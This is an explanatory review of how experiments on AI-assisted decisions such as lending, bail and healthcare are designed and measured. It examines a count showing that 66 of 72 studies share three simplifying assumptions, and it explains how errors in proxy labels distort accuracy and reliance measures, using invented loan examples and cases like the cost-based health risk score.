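# Laboratory Experiments on Human-AI Decision-Making and the Deployment Conditions They Omit

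## How experiments on AI-assisted decisions are built

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model gives a prediction or recommendation about a case, and a person makes the final decision. The model's output is called AI advice, and the person can follow it or ignore it. For example, a loan officer might see a predicted risk of default beside an application, and a judge deciding on bail might see a score for the chance that the defendant will fail to return to court. Deployment means using such a system for real decisions that affect people.

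Much of what researchers believe about how people handle AI advice comes from studies rather than deployment. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, gathered more than 100 papers on studies with human participants, covering tasks from criminal justice and medicine to music recommendation. Developers and lawmakers often rely on people to catch a model's mistakes, and these studies provide much of the evidence on how well people do so. But of the 72 experiments that Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Ground(less) Truth*, 66 shared the same three simplifying assumptions. If the conditions that experiments leave out matter, people who catch a model's mistakes in a study may catch fewer of them in a bank or a courtroom.

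### The standard procedure

Researchers start with past cases that already have a recorded answer, because they need one to score each decision. Lai and colleagues found that the choice of task depends largely on which ready-made datasets are available. Recidivism prediction (guessing whether a person will offend again) became a standard task because of two popular datasets on criminal defendants, while hiring, for which there is little public data, was studied far less.

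A loan experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, shows the remaining steps. They took a public set of 614 loan requests, each with a recorded outcome of "accept" or "reject". They trained a model on four fifths of the requests and tested it on the rest, where it was right about 83% of the time. From the test requests they picked eight for practice and eight for the scored round. Some researchers instead write the AI's answers themselves, in a "Wizard of Oz" study. This lets them decide exactly when the AI errs but makes the experiment somewhat less realistic.

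Cau and Spano then recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. The participants had little experience with lending, rating it 1.83 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. For each loan request, they read eleven attributes, and most also saw the AI advice, which consisted of a recommendation to accept or reject, the model's confidence in it, and the 83% accuracy figure. They then accepted or rejected the request. The software revealed the recorded answer after every decision during practice but not during the scored round. Participants earned a flat £2.70 plus 12 pence for every decision that matched the recorded answer, and the session took 18 minutes on average.

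The last step is to compare how people decide with different versions of the screen, known as conditions. Cau and Spano divided participants evenly among six conditions: one without AI, one with the AI advice alone, and four that added some kind of explanation. If one group does better than another, the researchers attribute the difference to the screen. Other teams put every participant through every condition. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), for example, non-experts made parole decisions both with and without a line reading either "AI recommends to Grant Parole" or "AI recommends to Deny Parole". The experimenters counterbalanced the order of the conditions so that practice and fatigue would not favour one of them.

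Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recoded 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Participants typically took part in one session and judged around 30 cases without ever learning the correct answers. All of the comparisons took place in a laboratory or online.

### An invented loan study

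The following example is invented. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy and describe no real lender or experiment.

Participants judge 100 past loan applications, half of which ended in default. Approving a loan that the borrower repaid counts as right, and so does refusing one that ended in default. The AI flags 80% of the defaulters and wrongly flags 20% of the others:

| Recorded answer | AI flags it | AI does not flag it | Total |
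|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Repaid | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A flag amounts to advice to refuse the application, and no flag amounts to advice to approve it. The AI is therefore right on 80 applications, 40 from defaulters and 40 from repayers. One group of participants works without the AI and is right on 70 on average, while another group sees the flags and is right on 78.

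### What researchers vary

Explanations have drawn the most attention. Lai and colleagues attribute this partly to a surge of work on explainable AI, the branch of computer science concerned with showing why a model gave a particular output. A feature-based explanation in the loan study would be a chart of how far income, loan size and other features pushed the model towards its flag. An example-based explanation would show similar past applications, a rule-based one would give an if-then statement that covers the case, and a counterfactual one would name a change that would have reversed the advice, such as a higher income.

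Cau and Spano compared all four kinds of explanation and expected the feature-based kind to produce the most accurate decisions. Their test did not confirm this at the .01 threshold they had set to account for testing several hypotheses (p = .035). Counterfactual explanations raised accuracy in a follow-up analysis, which is weaker evidence than a planned test, but participants rated them harder to understand than feature-based ones.

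Confidence displays are a second common manipulation. A model that is 95% sure of a default presumably deserves more weight than one that is 55% sure. In Cau and Spano's study, participants agreed with the AI more often when its confidence was high, and they found those cases easier. But among the eight scored requests, the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones, because the researchers had deliberately included extra errors to see whether people would follow them. The study is therefore good evidence that people agree more with an AI that displays high confidence, but it provides little evidence about whether they can use confidence well when it is a reliable guide.

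Researchers also vary the timing of the advice. In a concurrent design, the advice appears with the case. In a sequential design, the participant answers first, then sees the advice and may revise the answer. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), another loan experiment, uses the sequential form and describes it as "a widely adopted setup", though its measured prevalence depends on which studies are counted. Of the 370 comparisons that Berger and colleagues coded, 236 were concurrent and 114 sequential. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found sequential designs in 20 of 22 studies, but it selected studies that measure whether people follow advice appropriately, and many of those measures require an answer given before the advice.

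In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants estimated the risk posed by each of 50 criminal defendants, and an algorithm then determined whether to offer advice. In one version, its only advice was a message that the participant's current estimate was likely to have a high error.

Lai and colleagues note that making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice forces them to think more deliberately about the case. A researcher who asks for a first answer only to measure how participants revise it therefore also changes how they decide. If a lender's software shows the flag on the same screen as the application, a sequential experiment would probably understate how much its officers rely on the flag.

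### What researchers measure

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that match the recorded answer, is the usual score. Sixteen of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined report it. When participants give a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers need a different formula. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* used the Brier score, here defined as

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

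where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who puts the risk at 40% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.84 if it does not. On average a participant earns most by reporting the probability they actually believe, so the formula gives them no reason to exaggerate. Payment rules differ from study to study all the same. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants played bank loan officers and lost up to 10 cents for turning away a borrower who had in fact repaid.

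Accuracy does not reveal how people got there. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In the invented study the AI gives right advice on 80 applications and wrong advice on 20, and with only two possible decisions, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up right. So:

right decisions = 80 − (right advice rejected) + (wrong advice rejected)

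Many combinations of accepted and rejected advice produce a score of 78. Participants might accept all 20 pieces of wrong advice and reject 2 of the 80 pieces of right advice, or they might reject 8 of the wrong pieces and 10 of the right ones. The over-reliance rate is 100% in the first case and 60% in the second. If a lender keeps human reviewers to catch the AI's errors, reviewers like the first group would catch none and reviewers like the second would catch 8 of 20, although both groups are equally accurate.

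Experiments now commonly measure how often participants follow correct recommendations separately from how often they follow incorrect ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study on lending, found that participants followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones, even when the AI gave no explanation. This is some evidence that they could tell the two apart, but a person who knew a little about loans and ignored the AI would show the same pattern, because their own correct answers would tend to match the AI's.

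Because of this coincidence problem, some researchers use a narrower definition. They take the first answer from a sequential design and look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance is then the tendency to switch from a wrong answer to right advice, and relative self-reliance is the tendency to keep a right answer despite wrong advice. About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis examined use these measures. The choice of definition changes the results. If a participant intends to approve a loan that ended in default and the AI also advises approval, the older definition counts the approval as over-reliance, while the newer one leaves the case out because the advice changed nothing. Two papers on "appropriate reliance" may therefore report different quantities.

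Complementarity, which Berger and colleagues call synergy, means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. This is a much harder test than improvement over the unaided person. In the invented study, the AI lifts people from 70 to 78, but the AI alone gets 80, so there is no complementarity. A paper could truthfully report that AI advice improved human decisions by eight points, even though people with the AI did two points worse than the AI alone. In the studies that Berger and colleagues recoded, the combination also did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

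Many studies also include questionnaires about trust, confidence or mental effort. These record attitudes, which can differ from behaviour. For example, a person may distrust a system and still follow it under time pressure.

### What a result can support

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that what the researchers changed caused the difference they observed. Suppose a coin toss decided which participants in the invented study saw the flags, and everyone judged the same 100 applications. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike in skill and effort, so the flags are the only plausible cause of the eight-point gain and the study has strong internal validity.

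Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions match the setting its conclusions are about. The invented study has low ecological validity for conclusions about loan officers at a bank. Its participants are members of the public who have never refused anyone a loan, and they work through a tidy file with no applicant to talk to, no queue and no manager. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists similar defects, an artificial interface "with no distractions, time pressure, or organizational context", as reasons why performance in deployment may differ substantially.

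Generalisability, or external validity, is whether a finding holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. The eight-point gain might shrink for experienced officers who already score 80 unaided, or vanish with a model whose mistakes are harder to spot. Randomisation supports a claim only about what the flags did for these participants on these applications, and extending that claim to other people or systems needs further argument.

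A study can match one setting closely and still generalise poorly. An experiment inside a single bank, using that bank's officers and software, would have high ecological validity for that bank but might mislead a second bank with different customers. An artificial study, meanwhile, may produce a finding that holds nearly everywhere. Realism can also reduce internal validity. If a bank lets officers turn the flags on when they like, the officers who do so may be the more careful ones, and the comparison then mixes the effect of the flags with the effect of being careful.

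A measure has construct reliability if it gives consistent results. For example, participants who fill in a reliable trust questionnaire on Monday and again on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between, should get roughly the same scores. Lai and colleagues found that researchers often write their own survey items and seldom validate or reuse them, so the consistency of many trust scores is unclear. Behavioural measures can have the same weakness. Each participant in Cau and Spano's scored round saw only three wrong recommendations, so a personal over-reliance score could take just four values and might well change if they repeated the round.

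A threat to reliability, by contrast, is a deployment condition that can make the recorded answers, the AI's predictions or the joint decisions worse than an experiment suggested. For example, a recession could change which borrowers default, and the AI might then flag far fewer than 80% of them, even if the trust questionnaire still gave consistent scores.

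## The review of 72 experiments and what it counted

The figure of 66 out of 72 comes from a paper that is mostly about data. Guerdan and colleagues, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, were concerned that models learn to predict whatever label an organisation has on record, while the people using those models care about something broader. They use the term "target variable bias" for any systematic gap between the two. To separate its sources, they drew a diagram of how a decision tool's data are generated and marked which part of it each of 72 published experiments had studied. How much can be concluded from the figure depends on how they drew the diagram, chose the experiments and classified them.

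### The diagram

A causal diagram shows each variable as a node and puts an arrow from one node to another if the first influences the second. A missing arrow also has a meaning, which is that one variable has no direct influence on the other. The diagram has six main nodes, and a bank that lends with the help of a model has an example of each:

- Case data (X) are the facts the model receives, such as the applicant's income, the size of the loan and past repayments. The loan officer can usually see them too.
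- Human-only information (Z) is whatever the officer knows and the model does not. An applicant might explain over the phone that she missed two payments while changing jobs.
- The AI prediction is the flag that marks an application as a likely default.
- The human decision is the officer's approval or refusal. Together with the AI prediction it forms a box labelled D, the joint decision.
- The target outcome (Y*) is what the bank really wants to know about, here creditworthiness. Nobody can observe it directly.
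- The proxy label (Y) is the recorded quantity that stands in for it, such as a default within two years.

In the diagram, arrows run from the case data to both the AI prediction and the human decision, while information that only the human has points to the human decision alone. A measurement model links the target outcome to the proxy label. It is a rule for turning something nobody can observe into something a bank can record. A bank that uses defaults as the label is already applying such a rule, perhaps without realizing it. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, sketched an earlier version of the diagram and noted that a borrower may default because of a natural disaster, which reveals little about how responsibly that person handles money.

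Another arrow runs from the joint decision to both outcomes. A bank finds out whether people default only if it lends to them, and the loan itself may change how well they can repay. Guerdan and colleagues call such tasks decision-dependent. If participants guess the price of a house that has already sold, their guesses can't affect the price, so the task is decision-independent and there is no such arrow. The direction of the links between the facts of a case and its outcomes varies by field. A low income may cause a default, whereas in medicine the disease causes the test result.

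The diagram shows five sources of target variable bias. Outcome measurement error is a systematic mismatch between the target outcome and its label, which can affect any task. The other four arise only in decision-dependent tasks. Intervention effects occur when the decision changes the outcome. Selective labels occur because the bank has repayment records only for the loans it approved. Selection bias means that past officers favoured some kinds of applicant, so the records over-represent those applicants. Confounding means that something missing from the file affected both the officer's decision and the outcome.

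They built the diagram from documented failures in courts, child welfare, medicine and hiring, looked for counterexamples, and discussed it with researchers in other disciplines. They deliberately left out the decision-maker's training, workflow and way of reaching a decision, since earlier work had covered those. This affects the count because the factors experimenters usually vary, which are explanations, confidence displays and the timing of advice, all fall inside the single box for the joint decision, while each data problem gets its own arrow or node. A diagram with separate nodes for explanations and timing would spread the same 72 experiments more widely. The review's finding that most experiments examine "a narrow sub-region" of the diagram is therefore partly a result of how the diagram was drawn. Its more specific finding, about which conditions the experiments hold fixed, does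 not depend on the drawing.

### How the authors chose the experiments

Guerdan and colleagues started from the inventory by Lai and colleagues, who had searched the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of seven conferences. Four cover human-computer interaction, cooperative work, intelligent interfaces, and fairness and accountability, and three cover language processing. Lai and colleagues also added papers they already knew, and checked each paper's references and the later papers citing it. The whole search produced more than 130 papers. They kept those that evaluated a decision task with human participants, and dropped studies of debugging, gaming and creative work. The number remaining is a little unclear, since their methods section gives "over 80" papers in scope and their abstract gives over 100. Guerdan and colleagues cite the larger figure.

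The review added to this inventory studies published in 2022 at the same venues and recent preprints. It then kept only tasks in which a model makes a prediction, whether of a future event, a human annotation or a fact such as the nutritional content of a meal. It excluded studies focused on language-processing tasks, tasks in which the AI generates text or images, and tasks in which one decision feeds into the next.

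Seventy-two studies remained, but readers cannot trace how the team reached that number because the review does not report how many came from the inventory, how many were added, or how many each exclusion removed. The boundaries of the sample are also less clear than the description suggests. Although the review excluded language-processing studies, the sample includes one in which participants guess a person's occupation from a written biography and another about toxic online comments. It also includes a 2015 study from a psychology journal, which probably came in through the references, since Lai and colleagues list it. Another team following the written rules would quite possibly end up with a somewhat different set.

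### What they found

In 66 of the 72 studies, or about 92%, the experimenters changed something about the joint decision and measured the effect using only case data and a proxy label. According to Guerdan and colleagues, such studies assume that

- the proxy label is equivalent to the target outcome,
- the human and the AI see the same information, and
- decisions have no effect on outcomes.

The invented loan study fits this description. It treats a recorded default as proof that the bank should have refused the loan, and participants see only the file. Every loan has already ended, so participants' decisions cannot change the outcomes.

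Six studies covered other parts of the diagram. Hemmer and colleagues and Holstein and colleagues gave people information that the model lacked. Gordon and colleagues studied disagreement over what counts as a toxic comment, and Peng and colleagues studied selection in hiring. Two studies, one by Green and Chen and the other by Fogliato and colleagues, examined considerations other than predicted risk in court decisions.

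| Factor studied | Study | Year | Setting | Part of the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only information | Hemmer and colleagues | 2022 | House prices | Z to the decision, Z to Y |
| Human-only information | Holstein and colleagues | 2023 | House prices | Z to the decision, Z to Y |
| Measurement error | Gordon and colleagues | 2022 | Toxic comments | Y* to Y |
| Selection bias | Peng and colleagues | 2019 | Hiring | X to the decision |
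| Omitted payoffs | Green and Chen | 2021 | Courts | Q to the human decision |
| Omitted payoffs | Fogliato and colleagues | 2021 | Courts | Q to the human decision |

None of the 72 experiments varied intervention effects, and none studied several sources of bias together. Deployed lending tools face several at once. For example, a bank may have unreliable labels, no outcomes for the applicants it refused, and loan officers who have information the model lacks. An experiment that varies only one of these cannot show how they combine.

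Only three of the six exceptions appear to relax one of the three assumptions. The court studies are marked Q in the table, which stands for goals that compete with predicted risk, such as the value of a defendant's freedom. Q is not among the nodes the paper defines, so these studies leave all three assumptions in place. The hiring study does too, at least as the table describes it. Of the remaining three, the study of toxic comments collected people's judgements while the model was under development, and nobody made a decision with AI advice. Only two of the 72 experiments therefore had people decide with the help of AI while varying one of the three conditions. Both varied human-only information and used house prices.

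### How they coded the studies

For each study, the authors judged the "sub-region of focus", meaning the nodes and arrows that the experimenters considered in their design and evaluation. The count of 66 is based on this judgement. The authors also judged whether the task was decision-dependent, which they had to infer because most experimenters do not discuss it.

The review's appendix works through six studies in detail. In one, published in 2020, Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using data from the 1994 US census, and tested whether confidence scores and explanations helped. The review counts this study as covering case data, because participants and the model saw the same eight attributes, and the proxy label, because the recorded answer was whether the person's income was above $50,000. It omits the target outcome because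 Zhang and colleagues did not examine whether people had misreported their incomes. It also omits the arrow from decisions to outcomes because a guess about a stranger's income does not change that income.

By this fairly demanding standard, a study covers a factor only if the researchers examined it. In the 2015 psychology paper, Dietvorst and colleagues had participants predict how well business-school applicants would do as students. Their measure of success averaged grades, the respect of fellow students and the prestige of the first employer. The review codes the study as not covering the target outcome because Dietvorst and colleagues did not compare this definition of success with others, although the measure could be seen as an attempt to get closer to the target outcome than grades alone would.

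At least one coding looks debatable. In their biography study, Liu, Lai and Tan deliberately gave people cases drawn from a different mix than the model's training data. The appendix describes this as examining selection bias, yet it codes the study as covering only the joint decision, case data and proxy label. The hiring study by Peng and colleagues counts as an exception because of selection bias. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the paper does not give one.

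Readers cannot settle such questions for the rest of the sample, because Guerdan and colleagues publish no list of the 72 studies and name only about a dozen. They also provide no codebook and do not report how many people coded each study or how often the coders agreed. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, put their list of papers online and report that one author extracted the details, then all of them discussed unclear cases in a second round until they agreed.

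Coding errors could change the exact share, but it would take many of them to overturn the conclusion that very few experiments vary these conditions. If the biography study became a seventh exception, the share would fall from 92% to 90%. If only the studies that relax one of the three assumptions counted as exceptions, it would rise to 96%. Bringing it below 80% would require reclassifying nine of the 66.

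The choice of studies is harder to assess. Five of the six exceptions do not appear in the 2021 inventory, so Guerdan and colleagues must have found them some other way. Two of the five came out in 2021 at a conference that Lai and colleagues had searched, which suggests that the inventory was incomplete for that year. Kenneth Holstein, one of the review's four authors, also led one of the studies on human-only information. Researchers tend to know the preprints in their own area best. If that affected the sample, the review probably includes a larger share of the exceptions than of the ordinary studies, and 92% would be an underestimate.

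### What a study assumes when it holds something fixed

An experiment does not obviously "assume" a condition just because it does not vary it. In a causal diagram, leaving out an arrow means claiming that there is no influence. But most of the experimenters behind the 66 studies were not drawing causal diagrams, and Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between an arrow that is absent and one that a study ignores. In the appendix, they delete the arrow from decisions to outcomes for the income and biography tasks, but for the business-school task and a lending task they keep it and do not highlight it.

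In some experiments, the three assumptions are close to true. In 2019, Park and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture, and tested whether delaying the algorithm's recommendation improved their estimates. A participant's answer does not change the number of jellybeans, the recorded count is presumably right, and the participant has little relevant information beyond the picture. The assumptions become doubtful only when somebody uses the result to predict how loan officers would respond to a similar delay.

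In other studies, the conditions fail within the experiment itself. Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, one of the 66, used real records of loans and criminal defendants. The records showed repayment only for approved loans and re-arrest only for released defendants. According to the appendix, all five sources of target variable bias affect the study's model.

Errors in the recorded answers can make a study's conclusion wrong. Suppose the flags in the invented loan study changed eight decisions per participant, each time towards the recorded answer, raising the score from 70 to 78. Now suppose the records were wrong in those eight cases, and the AI flagged them as it did because it had learned from records with the same flaw. Participants with the flags would then have made eight more mistakes than participants without them, but the study would report an eight-point improvement. This is an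 extreme case, and label errors unrelated to the AI's advice would do less damage. Randomisation doesn't protect against this problem, because making the two groups alike doesn't correct the answers used to score them.

The 92% figure combines studies in which decisions can affect outcomes with studies in which they can't. Leaving out this effect does no harm in a jellybean study, but it may make the scores wrong in a lending study. It would be more useful to know how many of the 66 studies used decision-dependent data, but Guerdan and colleagues do not report this. They classify only five of the 66 individually, two of them as decision-dependent, and five studies picked as illustrations are too few for an estimate.

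Each of the 66, taken alone, seems justified in holding things fixed, since that is the point of an experiment. Someone testing whether explanations reduce over-reliance has good reason to use clean labels and give everyone the same file, because otherwise a null result could have many causes. But this does not justify a whole field holding the same things fixed, because then no study measures whether they matter. Experimenters could also state how far they expect their results to extend, but Lai and colleagues found that they often do not. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that readers check whether the experiment and the deployment involve the same kind of task.

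### What lies outside the count

The sample comes largely from computer science conferences, but some of the most realistic studies appear in medicine, economics and management journals. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), for example, cites a randomised trial of AI in stress echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart under exertion), published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, and a field experiment on how people and algorithms evaluate loans together. The 92% figure therefore mostly reflects one research community. The share might be lower in a sample that included hospital trials, though not necessarily by much, since a trial can take place in a real clinic without varying any of the three conditions.

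The review's restriction to prediction tasks matters more now than it did in 2023. A loan officer who asks a chatbot to summarise an application gets AI advice, but an experiment testing this would fall outside the review. It is unclear how to place such a system in the diagram, which assumes a model trained to predict one proxy label. The diagram also cannot contain loops, so no variable in it can influence itself through a chain of arrows. Such a loop arises when a bank retrains its model every year on the loans it approved with the previous model's help, or when an officer's reliance on the flags changes after months of seeing how they turn out.

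The review also stops at 2022, apart from preprints formally published later. The pattern still appears in more recent work, such as Cau and Spano's 2025 loan experiment, in which participants' decisions could not affect any borrower. But one study cannot show whether the share is still near 92%.

Nobody appears to have recounted the 72 experiments or extended the count to later years. The closest reviews measure other things. Raees and Papangelis (2026) examined the participants and types of AI in reliance studies, and warned that results from unrealistic AI systems may not carry over to real ones. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis that software agents update as new experiments on human-AI collaboration appear. It pools differences in performance, so it can show whether people do better with AI in the published experiments, but not whether the labels used to score performance were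 good.

The same method could in principle keep a count like this one current, with agents reading each new paper and recording which conditions it varied. However, *AutoAnalysis* acknowledges that agents can miss eligible studies and misinterpret experimental designs. The three assumptions would be hard for agents to code, because experimenters often don't report the relevant facts.

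## When the recorded answer is not the outcome people care about

Outcome measurement error is the systematic gap between a target outcome, such as creditworthiness, and its proxy label. Suppose a bank records a default whenever a borrower falls three months behind. It will consistently count seasonal workers who fall behind every winter and catch up every spring as defaulters, although it loses nothing by lending to them.

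This problem is separate from having an inaccurate model, which makes predictions that differ from the record. By that standard, the AI in the invented loan study is wrong about 20 of 100 applications. A better model might match the bank's records on all 100, but it would still flag the seasonal workers. Developers usually test a model on cases they kept out of its training, but this would not reveal the problem because those cases carry the same kind of label.

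Random label noise is different again. Here every record has the same chance of being wrong, as when a clerk occasionally ticks the wrong box. If a share ρ of yes-or-no records is wrong in this way, then

measured accuracy = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true accuracy

Suppose the records in the loan study were perfect, and the AI scored 80, people who saw its flags scored 78, and people who did not scored 70. If a clerk got 10% of the records wrong at random, the expected scores would be 74, 72.4 and 66. The eight-point gain from seeing the flags would shrink to 6.4 points, but the order would stay the same. Random errors make differences harder to detect, but on average they don't reverse them unless more than half the records are wrong.

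Guerdan and colleagues describe two patterned forms of error that do more damage. In class-dependent error, the error rate depends on the true outcome. For example, a bank that sells its worst loans to debt collectors might lose track of some defaults but never record a repaid loan as a default. In feature-dependent error, the rate varies with the facts of the case, as it does for the seasonal workers, so errors can affect one group more than another.

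### A loan officer who only appears to be wrong

In another invented example, a loan officer and an AI disagree about 100 applications. The record matches the AI's advice in 60 of them and the officer's decision in the other 40. Judged by the record, she rejected good advice 60 times, and a manager would probably tell her to defer to the AI more often. But if the record misstates the applicant's true creditworthiness in 25 of the 60 cases and 5 of the 40, she was right in 60 cases and the AI in 40.

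| | Record is correct | Record is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record matches the AI | 35 (AI right) | 25 (officer right) | 60 |
| Record matches the officer | 35 (officer right) | 5 (AI right) | 40 |

The officer was right 60 times and the AI 40 times. In 25 of the 60 cases where she appeared to under-rely on the AI, she was right to reject its advice. Deferring to the AI would have lowered her number of correct decisions from 60 to 40, although the record would have shown a rise from 40 to 60.

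The ranking reverses because the record contains more errors in the AI's favor than in the officer's. The officer's true score is 40 + 25 − 5 = 60, and she overtakes the AI whenever the errors in the first row outnumber those in the second by more than 10. Random errors would not reverse the ranking. If a clerk had accidentally reversed a random 10% of the records, a recorded split of 60 to 40 would imply a true split of about 62.5 to 37.5, so the record would understate the AI's lead.

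Errors could plausibly cluster in the first row because a model trained on the bank's records will tend to flag seasonal workers, as the records do, while an officer who understands seasonal pay will disagree with both. But an officer who has spent years applying the three-month rule might share the records' flaw and refuse the same workers, and then she and the AI would both be wrong.

### Every reliance measure inherits the error

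Over-reliance and under-reliance both depend on whether the AI's advice was right, which researchers judge by comparing it with the recorded answer. Narrower measures of how people revise a first answer use the same comparison. Someone who abandons a good answer for advice that matches a bad recorded answer is therefore counted as relying on the AI appropriately.

Even random errors in the records distort these measures. Suppose the AI gives right advice on 80 applications and wrong advice on 20, and an officer accepts all the right advice and rejects all the wrong advice. If 10% of the records are wrong at random, 8 pieces of right advice will look wrong and 2 pieces of wrong advice will look right. The researchers will count 26 pieces of wrong advice, of which the officer followed 8, so an officer who made no mistakes will have an over-reliance rate of 31%. With an AI that is right 95%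 of the time, the same officer's rate would be 68%, because the AI would make fewer real errors but about as much of its right advice would look wrong.

Researchers can count how often people agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, without knowing the correct answer. But these counts don't show whether people were right to agree, and Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

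The error also affects how researchers explain distrust. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Suppose that 100 pieces of advice match the record, but 20 of them are wrong about the applicant's creditworthiness. One officer rejects 16 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. A second officer dislikes algorithms and rejects a fifth of all advice, including 4 of the 20 and 16 of the 80. Scored against the record, both have an under-reliance rate of 20%. Scored against true creditworthiness, the first officer's rate would be 5% and the second's would still be 20%.

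An experiment whose labels are all correct cannot distinguish these officers either, because it contains none of the 20 cases on which they behave differently. To separate warranted distrust from aversion, experimenters would need to include advice that matches labels they know to be faulty, and check whether people reject it more often than other advice. According to Guerdan and colleagues, no experiment had done this by 2023, although field studies had found professionals who seemed to under-rely on tools with poor prediction targets. Child welfare social workers, for example, had raised concerns about what their tool predicted. If managers treat such concerns as aversion, they may pressure staff to follow a flawed model.

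### Checking whether a proxy is good enough

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. It differs from reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement. The three-month rule is reliable because it gives the same answer whenever someone applies it to the same account, but that answer is always wrong for the seasonal workers.

Since nobody can observe the target outcome, no single test settles whether a proxy is valid. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a partial test called outcome cross-validation, in which developers train a model to predict one proxy and then test its predictions on others. A bank could train a model on defaults within two years and test it against debts written off after five. If the predictions also hold for outcomes that experts link to creditworthiness, the proxy has predictive validity. Discriminant validity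 requires that the predictions be unrelated to conceptually distinct things, such as whether a customer prefers paper statements. This approach can miss a flaw that several proxies share. Re-arrest for any offence and re-arrest for a violent one both depend partly on where the police patrol, so a model that predicts both may still predict poorly who commits crimes.

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers ask how much measurement error would overturn a conclusion. For the officer with 100 disagreements, an excess of more than 10 errors among the records that match the AI would do so. A manager who has good reason to rule out such an excess can keep the original conclusion without knowing which records are wrong.

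Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed the Oracle Test in 2018 while studying a tool for screening calls to a child maltreatment hotline. In this thought experiment, researchers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns would remain, since better prediction cannot fix those. For the bank, a perfect predictor of three-month arrears would still flag the seasonal workers, and it would pass a borrower who keeps up payments only by borrowing elsewhere. The test needs no data, so anyone planning an experiment could apply it in an afternoon. But it doesn't show how large a problem is, and it finds only the problems that somebody thinks of.

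### Cost in place of medical need

Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these scores using a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It asked patients' own doctors to consider whether those above the 55th percentile would benefit.

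The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted future health care costs, and because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

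Obermeyer and colleagues in effect cross-validated the outcome by testing a cost prediction against illness. Cost had looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, because sicker people tend to have higher costs. The researchers found the flaw when they compared groups at the same score. The Oracle Test might have revealed it earlier, since even a perfect prediction of cost gives a low score to a sick patient who can't get to a doctor.

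The study examined the algorithm and did not measure how doctors used it. But suppose a doctor puts forward a Black patient whose score is fairly low. An experiment that judged the doctor's decision by the patient's later costs would probably count it as under-reliance on the algorithm, while one that judged it by the patient's chronic illness might count it as correct.

The problem was at least partly fixable. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though the trade publication HealthExec reports 84%. The fix was possible because the hospital already had a better measure of need than cost, and a bank may have no comparable measure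 of creditworthiness.

### When people disagree about the right answer

The target outcome can be unclear when the label is a judgement, such as whether an online comment is toxic. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. After the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. Developers usually merge such ratings into a single label, often by majority vote, and treat it as the correct answer, which can make a model look much better than it is. In earlier work that the paper cites, a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but its score fell to 0.73 when researchers took the minority's ratings into account.

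Jury learning preserves disagreement among annotators by predicting how each one would rate a new comment. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The software then draws many matching juries, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages.

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on 5,000 comments that were not used to train the model. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. The standard model was also much worse at predicting Black annotators' ratings (1.12) than Asian annotators' ratings (0.83), and jury learning nearly closed this gap (0.65 and 0.62). This advantage is unsurprising, since only the jury model has information about who is rating. Some of the improvement came from information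 about individual annotators beyond their groups, because a version given only the groups had an error of 0.81.

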